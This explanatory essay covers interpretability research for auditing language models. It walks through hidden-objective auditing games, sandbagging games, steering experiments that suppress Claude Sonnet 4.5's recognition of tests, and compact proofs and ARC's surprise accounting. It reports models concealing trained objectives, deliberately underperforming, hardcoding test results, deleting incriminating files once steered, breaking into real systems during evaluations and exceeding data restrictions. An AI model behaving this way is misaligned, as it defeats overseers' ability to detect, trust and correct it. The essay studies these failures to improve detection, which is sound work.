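The commenter who worried about hidden structure also asked what "full understanding" would mean. It can't mean that one person understands the whole model, because the model has absorbed more of the world's detail than anyone could hold in mind. Looking up the relevant detail for each question wouldn't guarantee a perfect answer either, because of the hidden structure. If Gao would settle for more reliable answers, the commenter saw little reason to call the project ambitious rather than pragmatic. The commenter still wanted most of this research to continue, and thought much of it more likely than other work to apply to future systems.

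A second commenter defended the ambitious approach by pointing to a limit of the pragmatic one. Suppose developers have a signal that detects deceptive models 80% of the time, and they keep retraining until it detects nothing. They may end up with an honest model or with a deceptive one that the signal misses. The more they rely on the signal, the more they favour concealment. Using it only to choose between finished models creates less pressure towards concealment than training on it directly. A deeper account might let developers find and correct the cause of the problem, and it might also be harder to evade. Another commenter added that, in the worst case, a model could encrypt its thoughts and pass every test until it was too late to act.

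A mathematician raised the possibility that researchers might explain the network separately on many small regions of its data, covering everything relevant without ever combining the explanations into one account of the whole network. These explanations would be enough to find faults in any region. They could also show that a fault is absent, provided that the regions covered every input the network might receive, but an unfamiliar input could fall outside all of them.

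Pragmatists and ambitious researchers both accept using partial explanations to find faults, but they disagree about how much effort should go towards the stricter uses. The pragmatists have no complete method for those uses, and the ambitious researchers so far have only small models and demanding tests.

### What people forecast

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet that within five to ten years there would be something like an MRI scan for AI, which would be very likely to reveal tendencies to lie or seek power, vulnerabilities to jailbreaks and many other problems. He worried that this could come too late, since he thought extremely powerful AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027.

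The 2027 goal is to find most faults, not all of them, and it was set before anyone had a complete inventory of what a model contains. Amodei reported that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but believed that even a small model might have a billion or more concepts. On that estimate, Anthropic had found about 3% of them at most.

It is hard to say whether Anthropic is on course. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated on 19 October 2026, Anthropic calls interpretability an important part of its alignment assessments and says all its recent system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models) include evidence from it. This shows that Anthropic uses the methods regularly, but not what share of problems they detect. Nobody has a full list of a model's problems, so researchers can measure that share only for faults that someone planted or another method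 found.

The roadmap doesn't mention the 2027 goal. It retires a separate goal about keeping models in line with Anthropic's published principles, originally set for 1 October 2026, while the company considers which alignment goals are most effective. Anthropic says that its early interpretability research focused on mapping mechanisms, and that it now increasingly applies its methods to real models to understand why they behave as they do.

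In 2024, Greenblatt forecast the chances of achieving the stricter aim. He estimated a 5% chance of full success before AI massively speeds up the research, and perhaps a 10% chance of success before AI makes human researchers obsolete. He would count it as success if people knew how to do the work but left the labour to powerful AIs. The period covered by his 5% estimate may be nearly over, since Anthropic now considers it plausible that its systems could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027.

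## Auditing a model for hidden faults

Auditing is a natural first use for methods that explain only part of a network, because an auditor can look for faults without a complete account of the model. Sharkey described what an audit might look like when complete accounts exist. Researchers have since tried simpler audits on models with planted faults and on commercial models before release.

### Working backwards from a worrying feature

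Testers usually search for inputs that make a model misbehave. Sharkey proposed searching for inputs that produce a worrying combination of features inside the model, which might expose deception even when the output looks harmless. An auditor could also trace a worrying feature back through its causes to something she could write in a prompt.

Suppose a feature for "hide this from the user" has a constant of −3, a weight of 2 from "nobody checks the logs" and a weight of 1.5 from "the instructions conflict". Neither condition alone activates the feature, but both together do, because 2 + 1.5 − 3 = 0.5, which is above zero. If each condition occurs independently in one prompt in a thousand, both occur in one prompt in a million, and 10,000 ordinary test prompts have about a 1% chance of including one. An auditor who can read the weights could directly write a prompt that combines them, if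 the labels are right and the weights aren't just interference.

Sharkey also wanted benchmarks that would score whether the right features were active when a model produced its answer, whereas ordinary benchmarks score the answer itself. For this to work, a feature has to mean the same thing on every kind of text in the benchmark. Lee and colleagues cite a refusal feature that researchers identified in chat-formatted text but that did not carry over to web text in the same model. A benchmark that relied on this feature could give misleading scores on web pages.

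### Publishing a decompiled copy

Sharkey hoped that developers of large models would eventually release a decompiled version alongside each original. He argued that society will depend on these models, and that versions people can understand would reduce the risk. Developers have the computers and training infrastructure to make such versions, and he thought it reasonable for them to bear some of the cost. Outside auditors would then always have a decompiled copy to examine.

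A standard format would also allow standard tests, such as tests for particular knowledge, biases or signs of dangerous abilities. Regulators could eventually require models to have certain internal properties. Developers would then show that their models comply, instead of arguing that the risk is acceptable.

No developer can follow the proposal yet, because nobody has fully decompiled a large model. The closest things to a full decompilation are public dictionaries of a model's features, such as Google's Gemma Scope for the Gemma 2 models and Goodfire's sparse autoencoders for Meta's Llama 3.3. Researchers have used both to audit models with planted faults, but the dictionaries have helped little so far.

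Tests on a copy of a model also miss anything in the original that the copy doesn't preserve. When Anthropic replaced the MLPs of its 18-layer model with transcoders, the resulting model agreed with the original on only half of the harder test prompts. Tests of the copy could therefore miss a fault in the original, so a rule about internal properties would also need to limit the reconstruction error.

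### A blind search for a planted objective

In an auditing game, one team plants a fault in a model and other teams look for it without knowing what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known game in March 2025. They gave a model documents about errors supposedly made by reward models, which score answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors and to conceal this. The model also exploited errors from the documents that it had not been trained to exploit, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of pleasing the reward model.

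Four teams investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and the fourth could only send it prompts. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) counts the first three teams as successful and the fourth as having failed. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke the behaviour, and searches of the training data.

The game shows that people can find a hidden objective without explaining the whole network. It doesn't show how much the internal tools contributed, because the teams that had them also had the training data, where they could find the documents about reward models. People also can't play again once they know the answer, which makes it hard to compare tools one at a time.

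### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can repeat an investigation as often as necessary. They planted 14 faults in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and invented citations. For each fault they made four models. They taught the fault through either sample conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. The gentler method rewarded discreet answers, and the tougher one also penalised confessions.

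The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool. At the end of each run it wrote ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
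| Continuing an answer that the agent has begun, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools uses the model's internals. Internal tools helped most with models that had learned from documents and received the gentler training against confession, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the tougher training, agents did about four percentage points worse with internal tools than with chat alone. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

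Sparse autoencoders did help in one case, where a model had a hidden scepticism of AI regulation. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, because it asked about particular laws after seeing features for AI governance and criticism of government. But it found the same fault in 14 runs with an activation oracle, and in 15 with each of two helper-assisted prompting tools.

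In another case, the model wrote the expected test results directly into its code when it couldn't solve a problem. The autoencoder showed features for the format of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The labels described only the kind of text that activated the features. A description that also covered what the features caused might have suggested the fault.

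The benchmark therefore tests shallow descriptions of activations at one layer, read by a fairly small model. Its results are weak evidence about what an agent could do with a complete account. Anthropic reports better results with natural language autoencoders, which put activations into words. On a different auditing benchmark, agents with these tools outperformed the baselines and could succeed without the audited model's training data.

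### When a model explains itself

A comparison of auditing tools can mislead if the model would have revealed the answer without them. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by training 720 copies of a small Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. One rule might be to approve a request if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. A third of the models learned to explain their real rule, a third learned to give a false explanation with complete confidence, and a third were not trained to explain their decisions.

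An agent saw ten decisions from each model, sometimes with the output of one extra tool, and had to predict further decisions. Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much a tool can help:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

I is the information that the tool adds about the model's decision, beyond what the model's previous answers and explanations provide. If they provide all the information about the decision, I is 0 and the tool can't improve the best possible prediction. A tool that adds 0.005 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits) can improve that prediction's accuracy by at most √(0.005/2) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

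Asking the models to explain their decisions worked at least as well as any internal tool when they answered honestly. When their explanations were false or missing, gradient-based methods improved accuracy by 3 to 5 points. These methods measure how much the decision would change if part of the input changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Their outputs mostly reflected the request's fields and values rather than which of them determined the decision. Zhong and colleagues argue that tools that struggle with such simple rules are unlikely to succeed at harder audits.

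*How to train your model organism* (2026) also found that an auditor's success depended on what models revealed. It planted biases in models that answer clinical questions and measured how often each model mentioned its bias in its written reasoning. An auditor without internal tools found the bias more often in models that mentioned it more often, with a correlation of 0.79. Auditors therefore have most to gain from internal evidence when written reasoning is uninformative. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, is harder to monitor, which makes the need for internal evidence more pressing.

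### False alarms

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports a game that the auditors lost. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test, for example to hide a dangerous ability. In the first phase, the auditors classified only one of five models correctly. They relied mainly on transcripts and prompts, and the opposing team had trained distracting behaviours into models, which made harmless results look suspicious.

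The auditors also had probes, simple classifiers that detect signs of deception in a model's activations. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagging model, but the distracting behaviours also triggered them. The auditors couldn't tell the true alarms from the false ones, so the correct flag was of little use. A tool needs known rates of both detection and false alarms. AuditBench's success rates cover only detection, because every model in it has a planted fault.

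Planted faults may also be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model, while a fault that develops during ordinary training may be more spread out. According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), it is also unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours would help with natural ones. Audits of commercial models avoid this problem, but nobody knows which faults those models actually have.

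### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic tested it on 100 invented scenarios, each with an opportunity to do something unethical. In one, the model worked for a company that had shared confidential techniques with students, and it could delete the incriminating files while nobody was logging its actions. Its predecessor, Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none, but in more than 80% of them it wrote that the situation looked like a test.

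Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes how researchers investigated whether this recognition explained the improvement. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and compared an early version of the model with the final one. The features that had become more active on the tests included some for fake or suspicious content, fictional content and machine-generated text.

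The researchers then collected 14 directions that might represent the recognition of tests. Ten were autoencoder features. The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as one stating that the assistant is undergoing testing and another stating that it is having a conversation. Subtracting the second prompt's activations from the first's gives a direction v for the difference. During the scenarios, the researchers changed the activations h at every position in the text to

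h′ = h − αv

where α sets the strength of the intervention. This is called steering, and here it makes the model process the scenario more as if it were real.

Every direction made Sonnet 4.5 mention tests less often. Some also made it misbehave, in up to 8–9% of the scenarios, although most had an effect of 1–5% or none. In the scenario about the students, the unaltered model refused to delete the files, but the steered model deleted them. Steering with ten random features as a control produced no misbehaviour, so disturbing the model's activations was not enough by itself to cause it.

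The effect varied between tests:

| Test | Model mentions a test | Misbehaviour without steering | Highest rate with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Even at its worst, steered Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less than Sonnet 4, which committed research sabotage more than 40% of the time. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests accounted for only part of the improvement.

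### What the 8% means

Neither the 8% nor the 0% is the model's true rate of misbehaviour. The 8% is the highest result from 14 directions, and it describes a model with altered activations. The 0% comes from 100 scenarios, and a model that misbehaves 3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing them all (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), even if it never recognised a test. The test scenarios also closely resembled ones Anthropic had used in training, so the model may have learned how to behave in them.

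The intervention may also have had side effects. The researchers adjusted its strength by trial and error and excluded garbled transcripts. When the steered model deleted the files, it didn't reason aloud about whether to do so, although it usually does when it misbehaves without steering. Anthropic suggests that steering may have made the model take every available action without considering the ethics, or may have impaired its reasoning.

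The random features make general damage a less likely explanation, but the direction v could still partly represent "this is a test" and partly "behave ethically", in which case subtracting it would weaken both. Anthropic thinks this unlikely, because the prompt pairs contain nothing about good or bad behaviour, but can't rule it out.

The researchers also examined an earlier version of the model without steering it. In transcripts that didn't mention a test, the activity of four of the features predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. Recognition seems to have some effect on the model's normal behaviour, but it explains little of the variation between scenarios.

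Anthropic found no evidence that the model wanted to fool anyone, though some retellings describe it as deliberately choosing the ethical action in order to pass. Recognising a test might simply remind it of its principles. Either way, the result is a problem for evaluation, since the model may behave worse in situations without that reminder.

Understanding very little of the network was enough to show that the 0% score gave too favourable a picture. One of the ten features is number 1,016,802. If Anthropic numbered the features consecutively, the dictionary had over a million, and these ten were at most 0.001% of them. The four directions from prompts needed no dictionary. Nobody had traced a circuit, and Anthropic says it doesn't understand the underlying mechanism.

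But the researchers knew what to look for because the model had repeatedly mentioned tests. When they compared features more widely, they found none for deception or secrecy among those that had changed. Anthropic describes these experiments as far from airtight and doesn't treat the result as proof that deception is absent.

### Later attempts

Anthropic removed parts of the training that had encouraged such reasoning and repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.5. *Tim Hua's Shortform* notes that steering again made the model mention tests less often but had little effect on misbehaviour. Hua, who had worked on similar experiments, suspected that the new training made the model rely less on the thought of being tested as a reminder to behave well.

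Hua would trust the result more if steering had completely stopped the model from mentioning tests, which might be possible by steering several layers at once. A commenter objected that the model might still be aware of being tested, because steering might only make it less likely to talk about what influences it. To find out, researchers would need to know how the model represents tests and what determines whether it mentions them. That knowledge would be valuable here, even though the original discovery didn't depend on it.

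The effect persists in newer models. Suppressing the recognition of tests reportedly increased deception more in Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, than in any earlier model. Anthropic writes that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appear to largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

### Internal evidence in release decisions

Anthropic now uses several methods to examine a model's internals before releasing it. For Claude Opus 4.6, it experimented with using activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features to investigate the model's behaviour. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the work on Claude Mythos Preview, lists features with labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "security bypass". Researchers can check whether these features are active during a suspicious action, even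 if the model's written reasoning sounds innocent.

OpenAI's researchers have used similar methods to look for the causes of misbehaviour. They strengthened or weakened individual autoencoder features and had GPT-5 grade the resulting answers. Many features could make a model more or less misaligned. This helps diagnose a problem that someone has already found, but it doesn't establish that a new model has no other problems.

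The structure of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives some idea of how much weight internal evidence carries. One of its main claims is that severe misalignment which affects a model's behaviour generally, and which nobody has noticed, is very unlikely. Four arguments support it:

- Earlier models give little reason to expect such misalignment.
- Anthropic's experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment makes it somewhat unlikely.
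- The particular training that these models received is somewhat unlikely to have caused it.
- The alignment assessment makes it unlikely.

Internal evidence mainly supports the last argument, where it supplements behavioural tests. Anthropic therefore treats it as one source of support among several, and states its conclusion as a probability, not as the share of the model that researchers have examined. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

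In the same report, Anthropic raised its overall rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It did so because models had broken into real organisations' systems in a series of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, and this evidence outweighed some of the earlier reassurance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, both published in September, keep the new rating.

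More cases followed in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions on data. The company considers these cases much less severe than the earlier incidents and says they had minimal impact. They still show that a release audit doesn't find everything a model will do.

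*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that some of Anthropic's conclusions are more confident than its methods justify. Monitors of written reasoning miss whatever the model doesn't write down, and many of the evaluators are models from the same family, which may share its blind spots. Evidence from the model's internals could help detect what the written reasoning omits, but it helps less with shared blind spots if a related model labels the features and decides which ones matter.

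### The value of an audit that finds nothing

How reassuring an empty audit is depends on how often the same audit finds a fault that is really there. AuditBench shows how much this varies. With chat alone, the agent recognised a model's excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs, but its deference to mistaken users in only 17. With Petri's transcripts, the numbers were 37 and 41. Suppose that before the audit each fault has a 10% chance of being present, and that the audit never raises a false alarm. The chance that the fault is present after a single audit has failed to find it is then:

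| Fault | After chat alone | After an audit with Petri's transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive concern for animals | 0.7% | 4.5% |
| Deference to mistaken users | 7.5% | 3.8% |

An audit that finds nothing can be strong evidence against one fault and almost none against another, and a report that stated only "we found no problems" would hide this difference. For the AuditBench models that were hardest to investigate, the average success rate across tools was 22%. At that rate, a failed search would lower a 10% chance of a fault only to 8%.

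Developers could measure the detection rate for their own models by planting faults in copies and giving them to auditors who don't know which copies have them. If auditors found a certain kind of fault in all 30 of 30 independent attempts, the developer could be 95% confident that auditors miss it less than 10% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). Auditors would also test copies without faults, to measure the rate of false alarms. Internal tools would be worth including in the audit if they helped find faults that prompting misses, whether or not anyone could explain the rest of the network.

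The measured rate would still apply only to faults similar to the planted ones. A model that developed a fault during ordinary training, or that recognised the audit, might be harder to catch than any of the copies. If nobody has thought to plant a certain kind of fault, auditors have no detection rate for it. An audit that finds nothing then gives little reason to change the earlier estimate of how likely that fault is, unless the auditors can also show that their account covers every part of the model where the fault could be.

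## Verifying a network from an account of how it works

A mathematical proof can sometimes rule out a fault in parts of a network that nobody has described, which an auditor can't do. It does this by showing that the network would still behave as required even if those parts did as much damage as their weights allow.

### What a proof states

A proof of this kind concerns a particular network, a set of inputs and a score for each answer. It establishes that

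average score over all the inputs ≥ b

for some number b. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, then b = 0.95 means that the network answers at least 95% of the inputs correctly. To show that a network never does something, a researcher would give every answer that avoids it a score of 1 and prove that b = 1.

Running the network on every input gives its exact score, but the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 sequences of four numbers from 0 to 63, which a computer can check. There are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token prompts from a vocabulary of 50,000, which is far too many. At the other extreme, a one-line proof can show that a network is right at least 0% of the time, but this is true of every network. Proofs that use some understanding of the network fall between these extremes.

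### The largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on 151 small transformers. Each had one attention head and no MLP, and had learned to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention a number receives by about 3.4. In the sequence 12, 35, 40, 23, 35 receives about 1/480 of the attention that 40 does, so the output is almost entirely a copy of 40. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

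The researchers turned this account into programs that read a network's weights and return a value of b. Each program comes with a mathematical argument that, for any network of this design, the value can't exceed the true accuracy. A mistaken account can therefore make b lower than necessary, but it can't make it too high. The tests of circuits described earlier offer no such protection, since a wrong account can pass them. (The arguments treat weights as exact real numbers, and the researchers left the effects of computer rounding to future work.)

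### Counting the cases

The "cubic" proof is named for the number of cases it checks, which grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It relies on attention producing a weighted average, which can't be worse than the worst element being averaged. The full argument is longer because the weights also depend on the input numbers, but it reaches a similar conclusion.

In the sequence 12, 35, 40, 23, the largest number is 40, the last is 23, and the other two are distractors. Suppose the network is right whenever the largest and last numbers are the same as here and the distractors are identical, as in 12, 12, 40, 23 or 35, 35, 40, 23. Then it must also be right when the distractors are mixed. So the proof only has to check sequences with identical distractors, and it can assume the worst order instead of trying every order.

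If order doesn't matter and the largest number is m, a sequence of length k has 1 + km + (k − 2)m² such cases. Adding these up for every m from 0 to 63 shows how much work the argument saves. The last column gives the average accuracy that the cubic proof certified for networks trained on each length:

| Length | All sequences | Cases with one kind of distractor | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
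| 4 | 16,777,216 | 178,816 | 95.3% |
| 5 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 266,176 | 94.1% |
| 10 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 702,976 | 91.4% |
| 20 | 1.3 × 10³⁶ | 1,576,576 | 88.4% |

For sequences of twenty numbers, the proof finished in under two minutes. Checking every sequence would have taken about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3.

The proof guarantees less accuracy than the network actually has. With four numbers, an average network is wrong on about 13,000 sequences, but the proof fails to certify about 787,000. It does not certify a sequence if any of the simplified versions fails, and it assumes the worst order even though order makes little difference in practice.

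### Shorter proofs, weaker guarantees

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, most of which gave shorter proofs than the cubic one. They measured a proof's length by the arithmetic needed to compute b. They also counted the numbers that have to be looked up because the proof doesn't explain them. Treating the network as a black box requires looking up 64 output scores for each of 16.8 million sequences, or about a billion numbers. The cubic proof requires only a few 64-by-64 tables.

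| Proof | Operations | Unexplained numbers | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ | 95.3% |
| Subcubic | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 70.2% |
| Subcubic, assuming that attention depends mainly on a number's size | 2²² | 2¹² | 67.5% |
| The same, without multiplying out the attention matrices | 2²¹ | 2¹² | 31.6% |

The subcubic proofs save work by treating all sufficiently small distractors alike. They count a sequence as wrong if another number is too close to the largest. If "too close" means exactly one less, 1,024,254 sequences, or 6.1% of the total, count as errors even if the network gets them right.

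Understanding a network can also tighten a bound with almost no extra computation. Suppose two parts of the network contribute to the same score. For one input the first part adds 10 and the second subtracts 10, and for another input the reverse happens, so the total is always 0. A proof that takes the worst case for each part separately gives a lower bound of −20, but the total can't be that low because the two worst cases occur on different inputs. A researcher who knows that the parts mostly cancel can subtract the shared pattern first and bound only what is left. Without this step, the subcubic proof certifies 34.9% instead of 70.2%.

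A more faithful account also gives a better guarantee. Among proofs that assume attention depends only on a number's size, the bounds were tighter for networks where this was closer to true. But across all the strategies, proofs that used more understanding gave looser bounds, because they compressed the network more and lost more detail. b is therefore a poor measure of an explanation's quality unless the length of the proof is also known. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a general test for this reason, with the tightness of the bound measuring an explanation's accuracy and the length of the proof measuring its simplicity.

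A proof has to allow for the worst values the unexplained parts could take, which Gross and colleagues call "pessimal ablation". This is a harsher test than causal scrubbing, which replaces those parts with values drawn at random from other inputs.

### Small errors that add up

The last row of the table, where the guarantee falls to 31.6%, shows the main obstacle. The network computes its attention scores by multiplying four matrices. Nearly all of the result follows the simple pattern that larger numbers get higher scores, and the rest looks like noise. In one of the networks, the noise can change the difference between two numbers' scores by at most 1.85. The scores of neighbouring numbers differ by about 7, so the noise hardly matters.

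But to find the figure of 1.85, the proof has to multiply out the matrices, which is the expensive step that a shorter proof is trying to avoid. The alternative is to put a limit on the noise in each matrix and combine the limits as if the noise always lined up in the worst way:

| How the proof limits the noise | Largest possible effect | In steps between neighbouring numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply out all four matrices | 1.85 | 0.3 |
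| Multiply out some, and bound the rest row by row | 7.9 | 1.1 |
| Multiply the largest stretching factor of each matrix | 43 | 6 |
| Multiply a cheaper measure of each matrix's size | 2,732 | 390 |

The numbers only go up to 63, so an error of 390 steps could make the network attend to the smallest number instead of the largest, and a proof that can't rule this out guarantees almost nothing.

The noise in the four matrices doesn't actually line up, but the researchers found no short explanation for this. They suspect that in many networks no such explanation exists. If so, the problem will be much worse in a language model, where errors can pass through dozens of layers. It would also affect any account that explains a network's main behaviour and treats the remainder as negligible, because the remainder has been observed to be negligible but not proved to be.

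Researchers have applied the method to a few other problems. Wu and colleagues (2024) used it on networks trained on group operations, which generalise clock arithmetic. *Evaluating Explanations* also cites later work by Jaburi and colleagues (2025). Gross and colleagues planned to extend the method to transformers with an MLP. They don't claim to know how to scale up interpretability, and they regard the difficulties in their proofs as difficulties in understanding the network.

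### Assuming there is no hidden pattern

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) funded the work on compact proofs but thinks that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable. Jacob Hilton explained why in ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (June 2024). A proof has to account for every way the parts of a network could interact, even incidentally. Often this means proving that a pattern is absent, which is hard throughout mathematics. For example, nobody has proved that each digit appears equally often in π, though there is no sign that any digit is more common.

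ARC therefore wants to replace proofs with heuristic explanations. These assume there is no pattern until someone points one out, and give the best estimate based on the patterns found so far. For the share of zeros among the decimal digits of π, the estimate is one in ten. Unlike the conclusion of a proof, this estimate can change if someone discovers a pattern in the digits.

ARC compares the program that would make such estimates to a proof checker. A proof checker takes a statement and a proof and accepts or rejects the proof, while the estimator takes a quantity and arguments about it and returns a number. Suppose the quantity is the sum of twenty digits. With no arguments, each digit counts as 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, and the estimate is 90. An argument that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5, and another that the second is 4 returns it to 90. With one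 such argument for each digit, the estimate is exact.

Researchers already reason like this when they study circuits. The weights between an early and a late curve detector in InceptionV1 suggest that the first activates the second. That would be wrong if another neuron cancelled the effect, but researchers reasonably assume that none does unless someone finds one. ARC wrote a heuristic explanation for the networks that find the largest number. The explanation's estimates of the networks' accuracy were much closer to the true values than the proofs' bounds were.

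However, a heuristic explanation guarantees nothing. The default assumption is that a network has no backdoor unless someone has pointed one out. ARC hopes to reach reliable conclusions by searching thoroughly enough for patterns, but it is unclear how anyone would know that the search was complete.

### Surprise accounting

ARC's answer is a measure of how much an explanation leaves unexplained:

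total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour, given the explanation

Both terms are in bits. The first counts the choices the explanation depends on, where each choice between two equally likely options counts as one bit. The second measures how surprising the behaviour would still be if the explanation were all we knew. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, which is zero for a certain event and one for the result of a fair coin toss.

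Hilton's example is a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs, each true or false. The inputs feed a top half made of seven AND and OR gates and a bottom half made of seven more. A final gate combines the two halves, and NOT gates invert the values on some of the connections. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs "true" for all 2⁸ = 256 inputs.

With no explanation, each output is a coin toss, so the total surprise is 256 bits. This matches the 256 cases that a brute-force proof would check. We can then notice three patterns, one after the other:

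- The final gate is an OR gate. This costs 1 bit, because it could have been an AND gate. An OR gate outputs "true" for three of the four combinations of its inputs, so each output now has a probability of 0.75. The remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 106.25 bits.
- The NOT gates in the two halves follow a regular pattern. This costs 15 bits and makes the two halves more likely to disagree, which raises the probability of "true" to 0.78. The remaining surprise is about 91.17 bits.
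- Wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and the reverse. This costs 7 bits. The bottom half is now exactly the opposite of the top half, so one of them is always true, and no surprise remains.

| Explanation | Cost of the explanation | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
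| Also the AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The second pattern reduces the total by less than a tenth of a bit, although the complete explanation depends on it. This supports Leo Gao's defence of ambitious research, since a partial account can look almost worthless until someone adds the last piece. But a researcher who had reached the third row of the table couldn't tell from the total that she was close to a complete explanation.

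### Why this is a standard of completeness

Total surprise can show when to stop looking for a better explanation. Hilton built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and then copying and negating it, so there is no further pattern to find. A trained network has no designer who can confirm this, but we can measure, also in bits, how strongly training selected its weights from all possible weights. If an explanation's total surprise is no larger than that amount, the explanation accounts for everything training contributed to the network's performance, and ARC calls this a full understanding.

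This standard adapts to the network, unlike a fixed threshold such as 99% of loss recovered. A lookup table may be the best explanation of a network that has memorised a list of unrelated facts. But if the network uses a general rule, an explanation that states the rule will have a lower total than the lookup table, so the lookup table won't meet the standard.

Surprise accounting resembles minimum description length, but it applies to a different problem: explaining why a given circuit behaves as it does. The shortest description of the circuit's behaviour is "always true", which doesn't explain why this particular arrangement of gates behaves that way.

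This method has its own unsolved problem. Someone has to decide what a real network's weights could have been, and no choice is obviously right. The OR gate counts as one bit only if AND and OR were the only options. If all 16 possible two-input gates were equally likely, the same observation would count as 4 bits. The strength of the selection is also hard to measure. The size of the network's file is an upper limit, but that limit is already 13,824 bits for a network with 432 weights of 32 bits each.

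### Networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters

ARC released the *AlgZoo* networks partly to test this standard. It has worked mostly on the ones that take a sequence of numbers and output the position of the second-largest. The aim is to derive an estimate of each network's accuracy from its weights, without running it on sample inputs and assuming that the rest are similar.

| Parameters | Length of sequence | Accuracy | State of the explanation |
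|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 99.99% | Full |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less full |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial |

For the smallest network, the researchers divided the inputs into six regions, in each of which the network computes a weighted difference of the two numbers. In four regions they only had to check which weight was larger. In the other two, the weights have to be almost equal, and they agree to about one part in 2¹¹. This predicts an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The explanation takes 14 bits for the signs and sizes of the parameters, 4 for the first four regions and 22 for the near-equality in the other two. The total, 40 bits, plausibly matches the selection that training applied.

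Checking regions one by one doesn't work for much deeper networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially. The researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks for the network with 32 parameters, but they are less certain that their explanation of that network is complete.

The network with 432 parameters has 16 neurons, and the researchers found clear roles for five. Some of these compute the largest number so far with one position left out, which is a sensible way to find the second-largest number. For the sequence 3, 9, 7, leaving out the 3 gives 9, leaving out the 9 gives 7, and leaving out the 7 gives 9. The smallest of these, 7, is the second-largest number. The researchers used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand, and it is right 99% of the time.

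ARC doesn't accept this explanation, though it would count as successful by many standards. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections that nobody has matched to the handmade version, and the explanation doesn't cover the errors its approximations introduce. The researchers can't use it to calculate why the network is right 95.3% of the time rather than 90% or 99%. Volunteers have since described more of the neurons, but largely from correlations they observed while running the network, and ARC wants the correlations deduced from the weights.

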